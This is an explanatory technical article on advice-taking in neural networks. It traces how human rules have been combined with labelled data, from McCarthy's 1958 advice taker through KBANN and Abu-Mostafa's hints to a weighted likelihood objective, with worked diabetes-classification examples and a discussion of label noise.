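# Advice-taking in neural networks: combining human rules with training data in a weighted likelihood

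## Labels, likelihood, noise and rules

Advice-taking, in machine learning, means using a person's general knowledge as well as training examples to shape what a system learns. Most systems that sort things into categories learn only from labelled examples. A person marks thousands of articles, images or patient records with the right category, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. But people who can label examples usually know more than the labels record. A doctor, for example, knows that obesity is far more common with one form of diabetes than with the other, and could state this once as a rule instead of labelling a thousand examples of it. Odom and Natarajan (2018), in *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models*, complain that most supervised learning treats such an expert as a "mere labeler".

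A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the ways of adding a rule to a network by what they change: the input data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), or the network's structure and parameters. The weighted likelihood changes the loss. It keeps the usual term for the labels in the data, adds a term for the labels that the rules give, and sets the balance between the two with a single number.

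Most of this section can be explained with one small task. The task is to decide whether a medical article is about type 1 diabetes (in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin), type 2 (in which the body resists insulin) or neither. In *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks*, Das, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested K-CLN, an advice-taking deep network for linked data, on this task with 19,717 abstracts and the 44,338 citations between them. The network receives each article as 500 numbers that measure how prominent certain words are in it.

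### Scores, softmax and likelihood

The network computes one score per label for each article. For example, an article might score 1.10 for type 1, 1.79 for type 2 and 0 for neither. Scores can be negative and have no fixed sum, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

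Here sₖ is the score of label k and pₖ is its probability. In the example, the exponentials are about 3, 6 and 1, which total 10, so the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The label with the highest score always gets the highest probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same number to all three scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

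Suppose a person has labelled this article type 1. The likelihood of that label is the probability the network gave it, 0.3. The likelihood of several labels is the product of their individual likelihoods, so if the network gives 0.6 to the label of a second article, the pair has a likelihood of 0.18. The product of thousands of such numbers is extremely small, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting the parameters to make that sum as large as possible.

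Textbooks and software more often describe the same training as minimising cross-entropy, which compares two lists of probabilities, q and p, by the formula −Σ qₖ log pₖ. If q is the label "type 1" written as the list (1, 0, 0), known as one-hot coding, two of the three terms are zero. The remaining term is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, which is the log-likelihood of the label multiplied by −1. *Probabilistic deep learning*, a set of University of Cambridge course notes, shows that the average cross-entropy over a whole dataset equals the log-likelihood of all the labels, multiplied by −1 and divided by the number of examples. Dividing by a constant does not change the best parameters, and the minus sign turns a maximum into a minimum, so the parameters that minimise the cross-entropy also maximise the likelihood.

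### Indicator minus probability

Training also has to know which way to move each score. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives, for the label type 1,

log p₁ = s₁ − log(exp s₁ + exp s₂ + exp s₃).

As s₁ increases, the first term grows at a rate of 1 and the logarithm subtracted from it grows at a rate of exp s₁ divided by the sum, which is p₁, so the slope is 1 − p₁. As s₂ increases, the first term doesn't change, so the slope is 0 − p₂. With any number of labels, the gradient on each score is an indicator (1 for the label in the data, 0 for every other label) minus the predicted probability of that label.

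With the numbers above, the true label had a probability of 0.3, so its score gets a push of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. Each wrong label's score gets a push of minus its probability, which is −0.6 for type 2 and −0.1 for "neither". The pushes always sum to zero. If training moves the scores by half of these amounts, the probabilities go from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to roughly 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The push shrinks as the prediction improves, and is only +0.05 when the true label has a probability of 0.95. Dive into Deep Learning gives the formula as prediction minus label because it differentiates the loss, which training reduces, but the step is the same.

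### The right label and the right probabilities

People want two things from these outputs, the right label and the right probabilities. The label is right when the network gives its highest probability to the correct category, which is enough for sorting articles into folders. The probabilities are right when, for example, about 60 per cent of the articles to which the network gives 0.6 for type 2 are in fact about type 2. Anyone who weighs the harm of a mistake against the chance of making one needs the right probabilities.

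Maximum likelihood training pushes the network's predictions towards the true class probabilities. Suppose a group of articles look identical to the network, and 60 per cent are about type 2 and 40 per cent about type 1. A prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.67. A more confident prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.98, which is worse, although both predictions rank type 2 first. Gibbs' inequality, a result from information theory, guarantees that only the true frequencies give the lowest expected loss.

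A network with the right probabilities also ranks the labels correctly, except where labels tie, but a network can easily rank them correctly with the wrong probabilities. Doubling all three scores in the earlier example changes the probabilities from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to about 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02 without changing any decision. Ordinary training can have much the same effect. Dive into Deep Learning notes that when a single-layer softmax model already classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters keeps lowering the loss, driving the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without moving the boundary between categories. Even when only the label matters, networks aren't trained on accuracy directly, because accuracy changes in jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction to follow.

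### Random and systematic noise

So far the labels have been correct. In practice some are wrong, and it matters a great deal how the errors fall.

Random noise is error that falls on examples by chance, as when somebody hits the wrong key and files a type 1 article under type 2. Suppose this happens to one label in ten, whatever the article is about. If the training data contain a single article of some kind, there is a 10 per cent chance that its label is wrong. With three such articles, the chance that most of their labels are wrong drops to 2.8 per cent, and with eleven it is about 0.03 per cent. Adding data averages out random noise in the sense that the correct label becomes more likely to hold the majority. This corrects the ranking, but the probabilities stay slightly off. However many type 1 articles there are, only about nine in ten carry the right label, so a network that fits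 them well will predict about 0.9 where it should predict 1.

Odom and Natarajan define systematic noise as the consistent mislabelling of certain types of examples, possibly through human or sensor error. In the standard example, from *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning* (Odom, Khot and colleagues, 2015), drivers commonly run stop signs, so a system that learns from their driving is repeatedly trained on the same mistake at the same kind of place. Tesla had this problem with version 12 of its driving software, which dropped the 300,000-odd lines of explicit control code in the previous version. In InsideEVs' report on a demonstration of the software, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said that only 0.5 per cent of people in the company's data actually stop at stop signs. Tesla had to train the system specially to obey the sign, and at one intersection in the demonstration the car slowed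 down without halting.

More recordings of the same drivers would not have helped, because extra data makes an estimate firmer but does not correct a frequency that was wrong from the start. A thousand passes through an intersection contain about five full stops, and a million contain about five thousand, which is the same share. In the coin example from the University of Cambridge notes, three heads in four tosses and three million heads in four million tosses both give an estimated probability of 3/4.

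Diabetes diagnoses also contain a systematic error, because doctors often mistake type 1 diabetes in adults for type 2, and do so more often the later the disease begins. *Misdiagnosis of type 1 and type 2 diabetes in adults* (2023) reports that up to 40 per cent of people over 30 with type 1 may have been misdiagnosed. Only some of these errors are later corrected. According to *The challenges of identifying and studying type 1 diabetes in adults*, around one in three people whose severe lack of insulin shows they have type 1 start treatment without insulin. Of that third, 47 per cent still report having type 2 after 17 years with the disease, which is roughly one in six of the whole group.

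These errors concern patients rather than article labels, but a network trained on recorded diagnoses would learn them. If 40 per cent of the labels in a recognisable group of type 1 patients read "type 2", the network learns probabilities of about 0.6 for type 1 and 0.4 for type 2, so it predicts the right label with the wrong probabilities. If more than 50 per cent are wrong, it predicts the wrong label too, and a larger sample from the same clinics only reinforces the error.

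### Preference rules and coverage

A person who knows about the error can state the correction as a general rule ("stop at stop signs without fail" is the version in Odom and colleagues). For the articles, Das, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge-augmented Column Networks*, give this one:

HasWord(a, "fat") ∧ HasWord(a, "obese") ∧ Cites(b, a) ⇒ label(b, type 2) ↑

The rule means that an article citing one on obesity is probably about type 2 diabetes. The letters a and b stand for any two articles, ∧ means "and", and the words "fat" and "obese" roughly represent obesity as a topic. Logicians call this kind of rule a Horn clause, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, followed by a single conclusion. Adding the upward arrow makes it a preference rule, with type 2 as the label to prefer for article b. A rule can also have a downward arrow for a label to avoid. If a rule names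 only a preferred label, all the others count as non-preferred.

Odom and colleagues argue that experts find it hard to quantify how much a property matters, so the rule contains no number. It requires only that, wherever its conditions hold, the preferred label be at least as probable as the avoided one. This suits the obesity rule, which is clearly fallible. *Reclassification of type 2 diabetes to type 1 diabetes in Asturias (Spain)* lists body mass index among the criteria that can separate the two diseases poorly, more so as obesity becomes more common, and gives this as one reason for the misdiagnoses. A rule that links obesity to type 2 may well be wrong on some of the same misdiagnosed cases it is supposed to correct.

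The coverage of a rule is the set of examples that satisfy its conditions, or the share of all examples that they make up. A program finds it by searching the citation network for every article b that cites some article a containing both words. If 2,000 of the 19,717 articles did so, coverage would be about 10 per cent. In the experiments of Odom and colleagues, coverage ranged from 27.2 per cent of the training examples, for labelling regions in microscope images of fruit flies, to 85.3 per cent, for working out from film credits who had worked under whom. High coverage does not make a rule good, since the rule may be wrong about most of the examples it covers. A rule that covers few examples can still help if those are the ones with bad labels.

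### The weighted objective

With labels and rules both in hand, training maximises a weighted sum of two log-likelihoods:

J = (1 − α) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α Σ log P(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the network's input for article i, yᵢ is the article's label in the data, and aᵢ is the label that the rules favour for it. The first sum, the data likelihood, runs over all the labelled articles. The second, the advice likelihood, runs only over the articles that the rules cover. The advice weight α ranges from 0, where the rules have no effect, to 1, where the data labels have no effect.

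Both terms are log-likelihoods, so the gradient of each with respect to the scores is the indicator minus the probability. The earlier article has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and the label type 1, so the data gradient for its three scores is +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1. If the article cites a paper on obesity, the rule favors type 2, and the advice gradient is −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1. With α at 0.25, the combined gradient is +0.45 for type 1 and −0.35 for type 2, so this step raises the score of the type given by the label. With α at 0.75, the values are −0.05 and +0.15, so the step raises the score of the type favored by the rule.

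This formula turns the expert's "probably" into "certainly". The expert said only that type 2 should be the most likely type, but the advice gradient on type 2 is 1 minus its predicted probability, which stays positive until that probability reaches 1. The advice term therefore keeps pushing the probability up after type 2 has taken the lead, though α and the labels in the data limit the effect. This may be harmless if only the predicted label matters, but it distorts the probabilities even when the rule picks the correct label every time.

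Papers differ on whether α weights the data or the advice. Odom and colleagues put it on the data in their derivation but on the advice in the algorithm on the next page. Odom and Natarajan repeat the mismatch three years later and report α = 0.9 for one group of experiments, which gives nearly all the weight to the data by their derivation but to the advice by their algorithm. This report follows Das and colleagues, who put α on the advice and 1 − α on the data, and converts figures from papers that do the opposite.

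## 1958 to 1996: from McCarthy's advice taker to rules compiled into networks

Programs that take advice are a much older idea than the weighted objective. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium in November 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) wanted a person to be able to improve the program's behaviour just by making statements to it, in a formal language, about its surroundings and the goal. The person would need to know almost nothing about how the program worked.

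McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, but he thought that a program "must first be capable of being told" anything that it is to learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already improve by adjusting the weights it used to judge positions. McCarthy did not believe that any existing scheme could discover an abstract principle of checkers strategy, because a machine can probably discover an abstraction only if it has some fairly simple way to represent it. He thought neural networks lacked this, since a change in behaviour that a person could describe in one sentence might not match any simple change in the network. Language was the only way he knew of expressing abstractions.

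McCarthy's worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises, each a separate sentence. Some are facts, such as at(car, home). Others are general rules, for instance that a person can walk between two places if both are in a walkable area. A deduction routine combines the premises into new sentences until it derives do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the program then carries out. A person could change the plan by changing a single sentence. If someone replaced at(car, home) with a sentence putting the car in a garage across town, the program could no longer derive the step of walking to the car.

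In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He asked how a program with millions of stored facts would pick out the relevant ones, and pointed out that a taxi might sometimes be cheaper than driving. He also thought it unwise to let a machine reason regularly from false premises. Oliver Selfridge answered that he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless, but that its premises "cannot be guaranteed". Even faultless logic can lead from a wrong premise to a wrong action, and the early versions that McCarthy planned had no way to correct a premise from experience. He hoped that people could later tell the advice taker how to learn.

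### Turning advice into procedures

Very few people tried to build advice-taking systems before the late 1970s, according to lecture notes from Cardiff University. One difficulty was that sensible advice often refers to things a program cannot see or do. In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) worked on converting well-defined but non-executable advice into something a program can execute, a process they called operationalisation.

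They took their example from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid winning certain cards. The later paper *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* gives the advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. Players can't follow this directly because they can't see each other's hands. A usable substitute might be to avoid suits that have already been led several times. The paper describes BAR, an interactive system that rewrites advice step by step and can turn the same advice into very different procedures, depending on the steps. An earlier program, FOO, worked on advice such as "avoid taking points". As Cardiff University's *Example Learning System* shows, a person first had to write this as (avoid (take-points me) (trick)). FOO then replaced "avoid" with its definition, producing a goal of preventing something during the trick. Das and colleagues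 did the same job by hand when they replaced the topic of obesity in their rule with two words that a program can look up.

Advice that a program can execute may still be bad. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow (1980), in *Advice-taking and knowledge refinement*, therefore added a second stage, which used experience to correct the person's advice. According to the summary from RAND, which published the paper, unexpected or undesirable results prompt further learning, which involves diagnosing and repairing the bugs that caused them.

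### Rules as starting weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that translates a set of rules into a network that gives the same answers. Ordinary training on labelled examples then corrects errors in the rules.

One of their two test problems was to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA that come just before genes and to which a protein called RNA polymerase binds. For this problem, DNA is simply a string of the letters A, G, C and T. One rule is that the protein makes contact if the DNA has suitable patterns in two regions, about 35 and about 10 letters before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene:

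minus-35 ∧ minus-10 ⇒ contact

Each basic fact about the DNA becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion such as "contact" becomes a hidden unit, and the final conclusion, "promoter", becomes the output unit. Each condition of a rule (an antecedent) is linked to the unit for the rule's conclusion. That unit multiplies each incoming activation by its link's weight, adds the results and subtracts a bias, which acts as a threshold. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts the result, z, into an activation between 0 and 1.

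Links that come from rules start with a weight of w = 4, or −4 if the condition is negated. Towell and Shavlik found that this value of w works well in practice. A unit that acts as an AND gets a bias of (P − ½)w, where P is the number of conditions without a "not". The contact rule has two, so its bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. When both patterns are present, z is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the activation is 0.88. When only one is present, z is −2 and the activation is 0.12. A unit acts as an OR when any of several conditions is enough for its conclusion. Its bias is w/2, or 2, so one active input will switch it on.

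| Conditions that hold | AND unit, bias 6 | OR unit, bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.998 |

These figures assume inputs of exactly 0 or 1. If the contact unit instead receives 0.88 from each of two other units, z drops to about 1.05 and the activation to 0.74, so conclusions become less definite as they pass through more layers of rules.

When rules share a conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own AND unit and joins those units with an OR. Suppose one rule has conditions 1 to 3 and another has conditions 4 to 7. If all seven fed into a single unit, conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7 would add up to as much as conditions 4 to 7 and would switch the unit on, even though neither rule was satisfied.

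At this point the network only reproduces the rules, so KBANN adds units and links that training can use to learn what the rules leave out. It first gives every unit a level, which is the length of the longest path between that unit and an input. It then adds any hidden units the user requests, at levels the user chooses, along with inputs that don't appear in the rules but that an expert considers relevant. Next it links each unit to every unit one level up, unless the rules already link them, and gives the new links a weight of zero. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight, which doesn't affect the network's answers but stops identical units from staying identical during training.

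KBANN accepts only rules without variables, so it cannot use the obesity rule, which applies to any two articles a and b. It also cannot mark one rule as more certain than another.

Training then adjusts the weights and biases by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how the error changes with each parameter. Towell and Shavlik had to replace the usual squared error because their networks start out with confident answers, some of which are wrong. With squared error, the push on an output's z is the label minus the activation a, multiplied by a(1 − a). For an output of 0.88 with a label of 0, that is about −0.09. Cross-entropy removes the factor a(1 − a), so the push is −0.88, the familiar indicator minus probability. This makes wrong rules much easier to correct, but wrong labels can also weaken right rules more easily. Towell and Shavlik mention that David Rumelhart and colleagues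 had defended the slow correction of confident outputs because it makes networks resistant to noise.

### The promoter experiment

The promoter data consist of 106 DNA sequences, each 57 letters long, half of them promoters. Michiel Noordewier derived 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules were useless as a classifier because they rejected all 106 sequences.

The rules still contained much information, and their main fault was that they were too strict, which training can easily fix. One rule for the minus-35 region requires the six letters TTGACA. Its AND unit has a bias of 22, so a full match gives a z of 2, and five letters out of six give −2. If training lowers the bias to 18, five letters are enough. Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN works best with rules that are too strict, and say they did not know this when they collected the rules.

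*Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990) reported an earlier version of the experiment. It used leave-one-out testing, in which a system trains on 105 sequences, classifies the remaining one, and repeats this until every sequence has been tested. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* page lists 4 errors in 106 for KBANN, 8 for a standard network with one hidden layer, and 12 for a hand-built method by the biologist M. C. O'Neill, whose work was also the source of the rules. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar known sequences, made 13 errors, and the decision-tree program ID3 made 19.

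In a larger experiment in 1994, Towell and Shavlik ran the leave-one-out test with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of random starting weights, which meant training 11,660 networks for the promoter data alone. KBANN beat all six methods that learned only from examples. The scoring made every method look better, since a sequence counted as an error only if the method got it wrong in most of the eleven orderings. In another test, with 80 training examples and simple averages, KBANN's error rate was 7.5 per cent. Cost and Salzberg had reported only four errors for PEBLS, a method that compares new cases with stored ones, but Towell and Shavlik couldn't reproduce this with their own version, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

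The rules helped most when data were scarce. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than a standard network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with the largest promoter training set. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the standard network needed more than 50.

KBANN lost its advantage on the second problem, which was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when it makes a protein. Before training, the 23 rules classified 61 per cent of the 3,190 examples correctly, mostly by labelling them as having no junction. With the largest training set, KBANN did two percentage points worse than a standard network. Towell and Shavlik blame the sparse rules, but also suggest that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a solution very different from the one the rules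 described.

To find out which part of the translation mattered, they built networks with the same units and links as KBANN's but with random starting weights. These did worse than KBANN on promoters and no better than standard networks, so the starting weights mattered as well as the structure. Part of KBANN's benefit also came from identifying the relevant inputs. Standard networks improved when their links went mainly to the DNA positions named in the rules, though even the best of them remained significantly worse than KBANN.

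Towell and Shavlik also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN beat a standard network even with one spurious condition for every two original ones. It also stayed ahead after losing up to 10 per cent of its rules. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the absence of something it should have required, did much more harm, and at 30 per cent KBANN fell behind the standard network. They corrupted only the rules, not the labels, so these tests show how well good data can make up for bad advice but provide no evidence about good advice combined with bad data.

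### Advice in the middle of learning

KBANN takes all its advice before training starts. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a system that a person can advise while it is learning. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. This usually takes a lot of training, which advice can shorten.

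*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, by Maclin and Shavlik, describes a system in which an observer watches the agent and occasionally makes a suggestion, such as to turn left whenever there is an obstacle ahead. The observer writes the suggestion as an instruction in a simple programming language. The system then uses techniques from knowledge-based networks like KBANN to insert the instruction directly into the agent's utility function, which estimates how good each action is. The agent may already have learned a lot by then. It continues to learn from rewards afterwards, which refines the advice and integrates it with what the agent already knew.

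The 1996 paper reports four experiments. In the first, good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward. In the second, advice helped at whatever stage of training the observer gave it. The third showed that later pieces of advice could produce further gains. In the fourth, the method outperformed a naive way of using the same advice. The project's grant abstract, on Grantome, adds that the advice need not be completely correct, and that the person giving it need not understand the learner's internal workings, a property McCarthy had asked for in 1958.

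### When the data are wrong

KBANN and Maclin and Shavlik's learner both treat advice as a starting point and use experience to correct it. This is sensible if the person's knowledge is rough and the feedback is reliable, as with the promoter rules, which rejected every promoter in a set of carefully collected examples. It is less suitable when the labels contain errors, because once the advice is in the network, the training objective has no term for it and measures only fit to the data.

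Suppose, for simplicity, that the contact unit is the output unit, that its rule is right, and that both of the rule's conditions hold. The unit's activation starts at 0.88. If random mistakes make 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the average push on z is 0.9 minus the activation, so training stops changing the unit when the activation reaches 0.9. The rule barely changes, with the two weights rising from 4 to about 4.07 and the bias falling from 6 to about 5.93.

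If a systematic error makes 60 per cent of these labels wrong, the average push becomes 0.4 minus the activation, which is −0.48 at the start. Training lowers both weights to about 3.2 and raises the bias to about 6.8, so z is −0.4 and the activation is 0.40. The unit now gives the wrong answer in the situation for which the expert wrote the rule. With the weighted objective, by contrast, the advice gradient would keep pushing the activation up at every step. The hints that Yaser Abu-Mostafa proposed in 1990 would do the same, because they stay in use throughout training.

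A larger network may not lose the rule so completely. Training from different starting points can lead to different solutions, and the splice-junction result suggests that the original rules can still have some influence after thousands of examples. Stopping early would also preserve more of them. But KBANN normally trains until every output is within 0.25 of its label on 99 per cent of the training examples, or until it stops improving or reaches 100 passes through the data. On the promoter data its networks learned the training labels perfectly, and nothing in the procedure would have stopped them from learning wrong labels too. In 2015 Odom and colleagues compared using advice only as a starting model, as KBANN does, with keeping it in the objective.

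In Maclin and Shavlik's system, the observer can at least step in again if the agent abandons good advice. KBANN has two safeguards of its own. One is an optional penalty on moving the weights away from their starting values:

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the starting value of a weight w, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the error on the data. λ is the closest thing in KBANN to the advice weight α, but the penalty measures changes in the weights, whereas the advice likelihood measures whether the network still predicts what the rules prefer. The penalty for each weight also levels off, and never exceeds λ however far the weight moves. Moving a weight from 4 to 3.2 adds 0.39λ, and removing the link altogether adds 0.94λ. Towell and Shavlik wanted the penalty mainly to keep trained networks readable, and did not use it in the experiments they report.

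The other safeguard is to declare a rule "definitional", which freezes its weights and bias. Towell and Shavlik did this in the splice-junction network for rules that define shorthand, such as the letter Y for "C or T". No data could prove such a definition wrong. Freezing a fallible rule like the one about obesity would protect it from misdiagnosed cases, but would also prevent correctly diagnosed cases from improving it.

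## 1990 to 2013: rules as terms and constraints in the objective

KBANN uses a person's rules only to build the starting network. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, instead kept each rule in use throughout training by giving it its own error measure, which training reduces along with the error on the labels. He called such a rule a hint. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defines a hint as any known property of the target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs that training is meant to recover. The property must come with a test that the target function passes and that a program can also run on other functions.

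Most hints relate the outputs for different inputs without giving the right output for any one of them. An invariance hint requires two inputs to get the same output. For example, a picture of a tree should still be labeled a tree if the tree moves a little to the left. A monotonicity hint requires that raising one input variable never lowers the output.

### An error measure for each hint

A program trains a network on a hint by generating examples of the hint and measuring how far the network's outputs violate each one. Suppose the target function is known to be odd, so f(−x) = −f(x). The program picks any x, runs the network on both x and −x, and computes the error (g(x) + g(−x))², where g is the network's output. If the outputs are 0.6 for x and −0.2 for −x, they sum to 0.4 and the error is 0.16. The error has a slope of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 with respect to each output, so training lowers both.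 The error reaches zero when each output has fallen by 0.2, to 0.4 and −0.4.

The program can generate any number of examples of the hint, even from inputs that never occur in reality, because they don't require the true value of f(x). But outputs of 0.9 and −0.9 satisfy the hint as well as 0.4 and −0.4, and only labelled data can show which pair is right.

Abu-Mostafa (1995), in *Scientific American*, illustrated monotonicity with two credit card applicants who are identical except that one earns less. A bank that approves the lower earner should also approve the higher earner. Suppose a network gives the lower earner a 0.7 probability of repaying and the higher earner 0.6. The error is the squared difference, 0.01, and training moves the two probabilities towards each other. Once they are equal or in the right order, the error is zero and no longer affects training. Unlike the advice likelihood,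 the monotonicity error therefore enforces only the ordering that the person stated.

### Weights and schedules

With several hints, training minimises a penalty function:

Σ αₘ Eₘ

Here Eₘ is the average error on examples of hint m, and αₘ is its weight. The labelled data are hint 0, the hint that the labels are correct for those inputs. With a single rule, setting α₀ to 1 − α and α₁ to α gives the same structure as the weighted objective, except that training minimises errors instead of maximising log-likelihoods.

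Abu-Mostafa turned these weights into a schedule that determines how often training uses each hint. If α₀ is 0.75 and α₁ is 0.25, a batch of 100 examples contains 75 labelled examples and 25 hint examples. The expected total error of the batch is 75E₀ + 25E₁, which is 100 times the penalty function. If the training steps are small, training on three batches of labelled examples for every batch of hint examples has much the same effect.

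The simplest schedule rotates through the hints equally, which tends to work when their errors are similar in size. Weighted rotation uses more important or harder-to-learn hints more often. Both schedules are fixed in advance.

The maximum-error schedule instead adapts during training by always choosing the hint with the largest error. Suppose the errors are 0.04 on the data, 0.09 on oddness and 0.01 on monotonicity. The network trains on oddness until that error drops below 0.04, then on the data. However, errors on different hints may not be comparable, and hints can overlap, so that progress on one brings progress on another.

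Adaptive minimisation, Abu-Mostafa's idea, deals with this by using a formula that estimates E, the network's true error on the task, from its errors on the hints. The program calculates the estimate several times, leaving out a different hint each time, and then trains on the hint whose omission gives the lowest estimate. If the estimate is 0.10 without the data, 0.06 without oddness and 0.09 without monotonicity, the program trains on oddness next, because poor performance on oddness contributes most to the estimated error. Çataltepe (1994), in *The Scheduling Problem in Learning from Hints*, developed a way to estimate E from errors on invariance hints, and warned that too much or too little emphasis on a hint may make it useless.

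### Monotonicity in credit and medical data

Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, combined a hint with a data likelihood. They assumed that the best function the network could represent was probably close to monotonic, and expressed this as a prior probability proportional to exp(−λE), where E is the monotonicity error. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable network is then the one that maximises

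Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λE.

In this derivation the weight λ represents how strongly a person believes in the hint before seeing the data. Sill and Abu-Mostafa set it to 5,000, somewhat arbitrarily, and did not try to optimise it. The number looks large because the errors it multiplies are tiny. A network trained on the credit data without the hint had a monotonicity error of about 0.0051, which would give a penalty of about 26 units of log-likelihood, the same as the loss from giving the true labels of 37 applicants a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. With the hint, the error was 0.00002 and the penalty 0.1. A weight is therefore meaningful only together with the units of the term it multiplies, and a λ of 5,000 is not equivalent to an α of 0.9998.

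The credit task was to use six numerical features to predict which of 666 card applicants would default. The medical task was to use five blood tests to predict how many drinks a day each of 345 patients consumed. Sill and Abu-Mostafa averaged their results over 200 random splits of each dataset. The medical errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of 1.

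| Method | Credit, test error | Medical, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Network, trained fully | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Network, stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
| Network with monotonicity hint | 21.8% | 0.830 |

On the credit data, the fully trained network's training error was only 15.2 per cent, so it had partly memorised its examples. Adding the hint raised the training error to 18.7 per cent but made predictions for new applicants more accurate. The improvements were modest but statistically significant.

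Only part of the hint came from human knowledge. The bank had kept the meaning of the features confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa could not tell whether a higher value should make default more or less likely. They assumed that raising a feature would either always raise or always lower the likelihood of default, and found the direction for each feature by training a linear model on the same data. If wrong labels had reversed the apparent effect of a feature, the hint would have given the wrong direction for that feature too.

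### True by definition

*How Hints Affect Learning* (Abu-Mostafa, 1994) compares hints with regularisation. Regularisation restricts a model to make it simpler, which may accidentally exclude the target function. A hint cannot exclude the target function, which satisfies the hint by definition, so a person can add any number of hints without this risk.

This guarantee doesn't extend to the obesity rule from the diabetes task. Some articles that cite work on obesity are about type 1 diabetes, so the target function fails the test, and a network that satisfied the rule perfectly would misclassify those articles. Wrong labels violate the theory in the same way, because hint 0 is that the labels are correct. If 10 per cent of them are wrong, even a perfect classifier has an error on hint 0. The maximum-error schedule could make this worse, because it would keep returning to a false hint as long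 as the network failed to satisfy it.

In practice, Abu-Mostafa could not always be sure that a hint was true. In *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1994), he used a symmetry hint to trade the US dollar against four other currencies. If a pattern in the dollar's price against the German mark tends to precede a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the mark's price should precede a rise in the mark. Abu-Mostafa, who also chaired a company called NeuroDollars, wrote that the ultimate test of the hint's validity was its effect on performance. The networks received the closing prices of the previous 21 days, trained on 500 days and then traded for 253. The hint raised the annual return after trading costs from roughly 5 per cent to 10 per cent, averaged over the four currencies and more than 150 runs for each. Networks trained with random targets in place of the hint earned about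 the same return as networks without a hint, and networks trained on the opposite of the hint did worse.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa recommended considering monotonicity hints whenever the target is at least roughly monotonic and the training examples are few and noisy. They reasoned that the benefit of a simpler model can outweigh the harm of a slightly false assumption, but they had no theory of when it does.

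### Rules as regions

Jude Shavlik, one of KBANN's inventors, later worked on a method that allows for wrong rules from the start. It is based on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories with a boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. In the linear version, each example gets a score, w·x − γ, where x is its list of measurements, w is a list of weights and γ sets the position of the boundary. Positive examples should score at least 1 and negative ones at most −1. Any shortfall is called slack, and training keeps the total slack small.

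Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, treat a rule as a region of the input space that must lie on one side of the boundary. They took two rules from doctors who predict whether breast cancer will return after surgery:

L ≥ 5 ∧ T ≥ 4 ⇒ recurrence

L = 0 ∧ T ≤ 1.9 ⇒ no recurrence

L is the number of lymph nodes to which the cancer has spread, and T is the diameter of the tumour in centimetres. A training example is a single point, but the first of these rules covers infinitely many possible patients, and a program can't check them one by one. Fung and colleagues used a theorem about linear inequalities, Farkas' theorem, to replace them with a few conditions. For the recurrence rule, these reduce to non-negative weights for L and T and a score of at least 1 at the corner of the region:

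5w_L + 4w_T − γ ≥ 1

Every other patient in the region has at least as many affected nodes and at least as large a tumour as the patient at the corner, so none can have a lower score.

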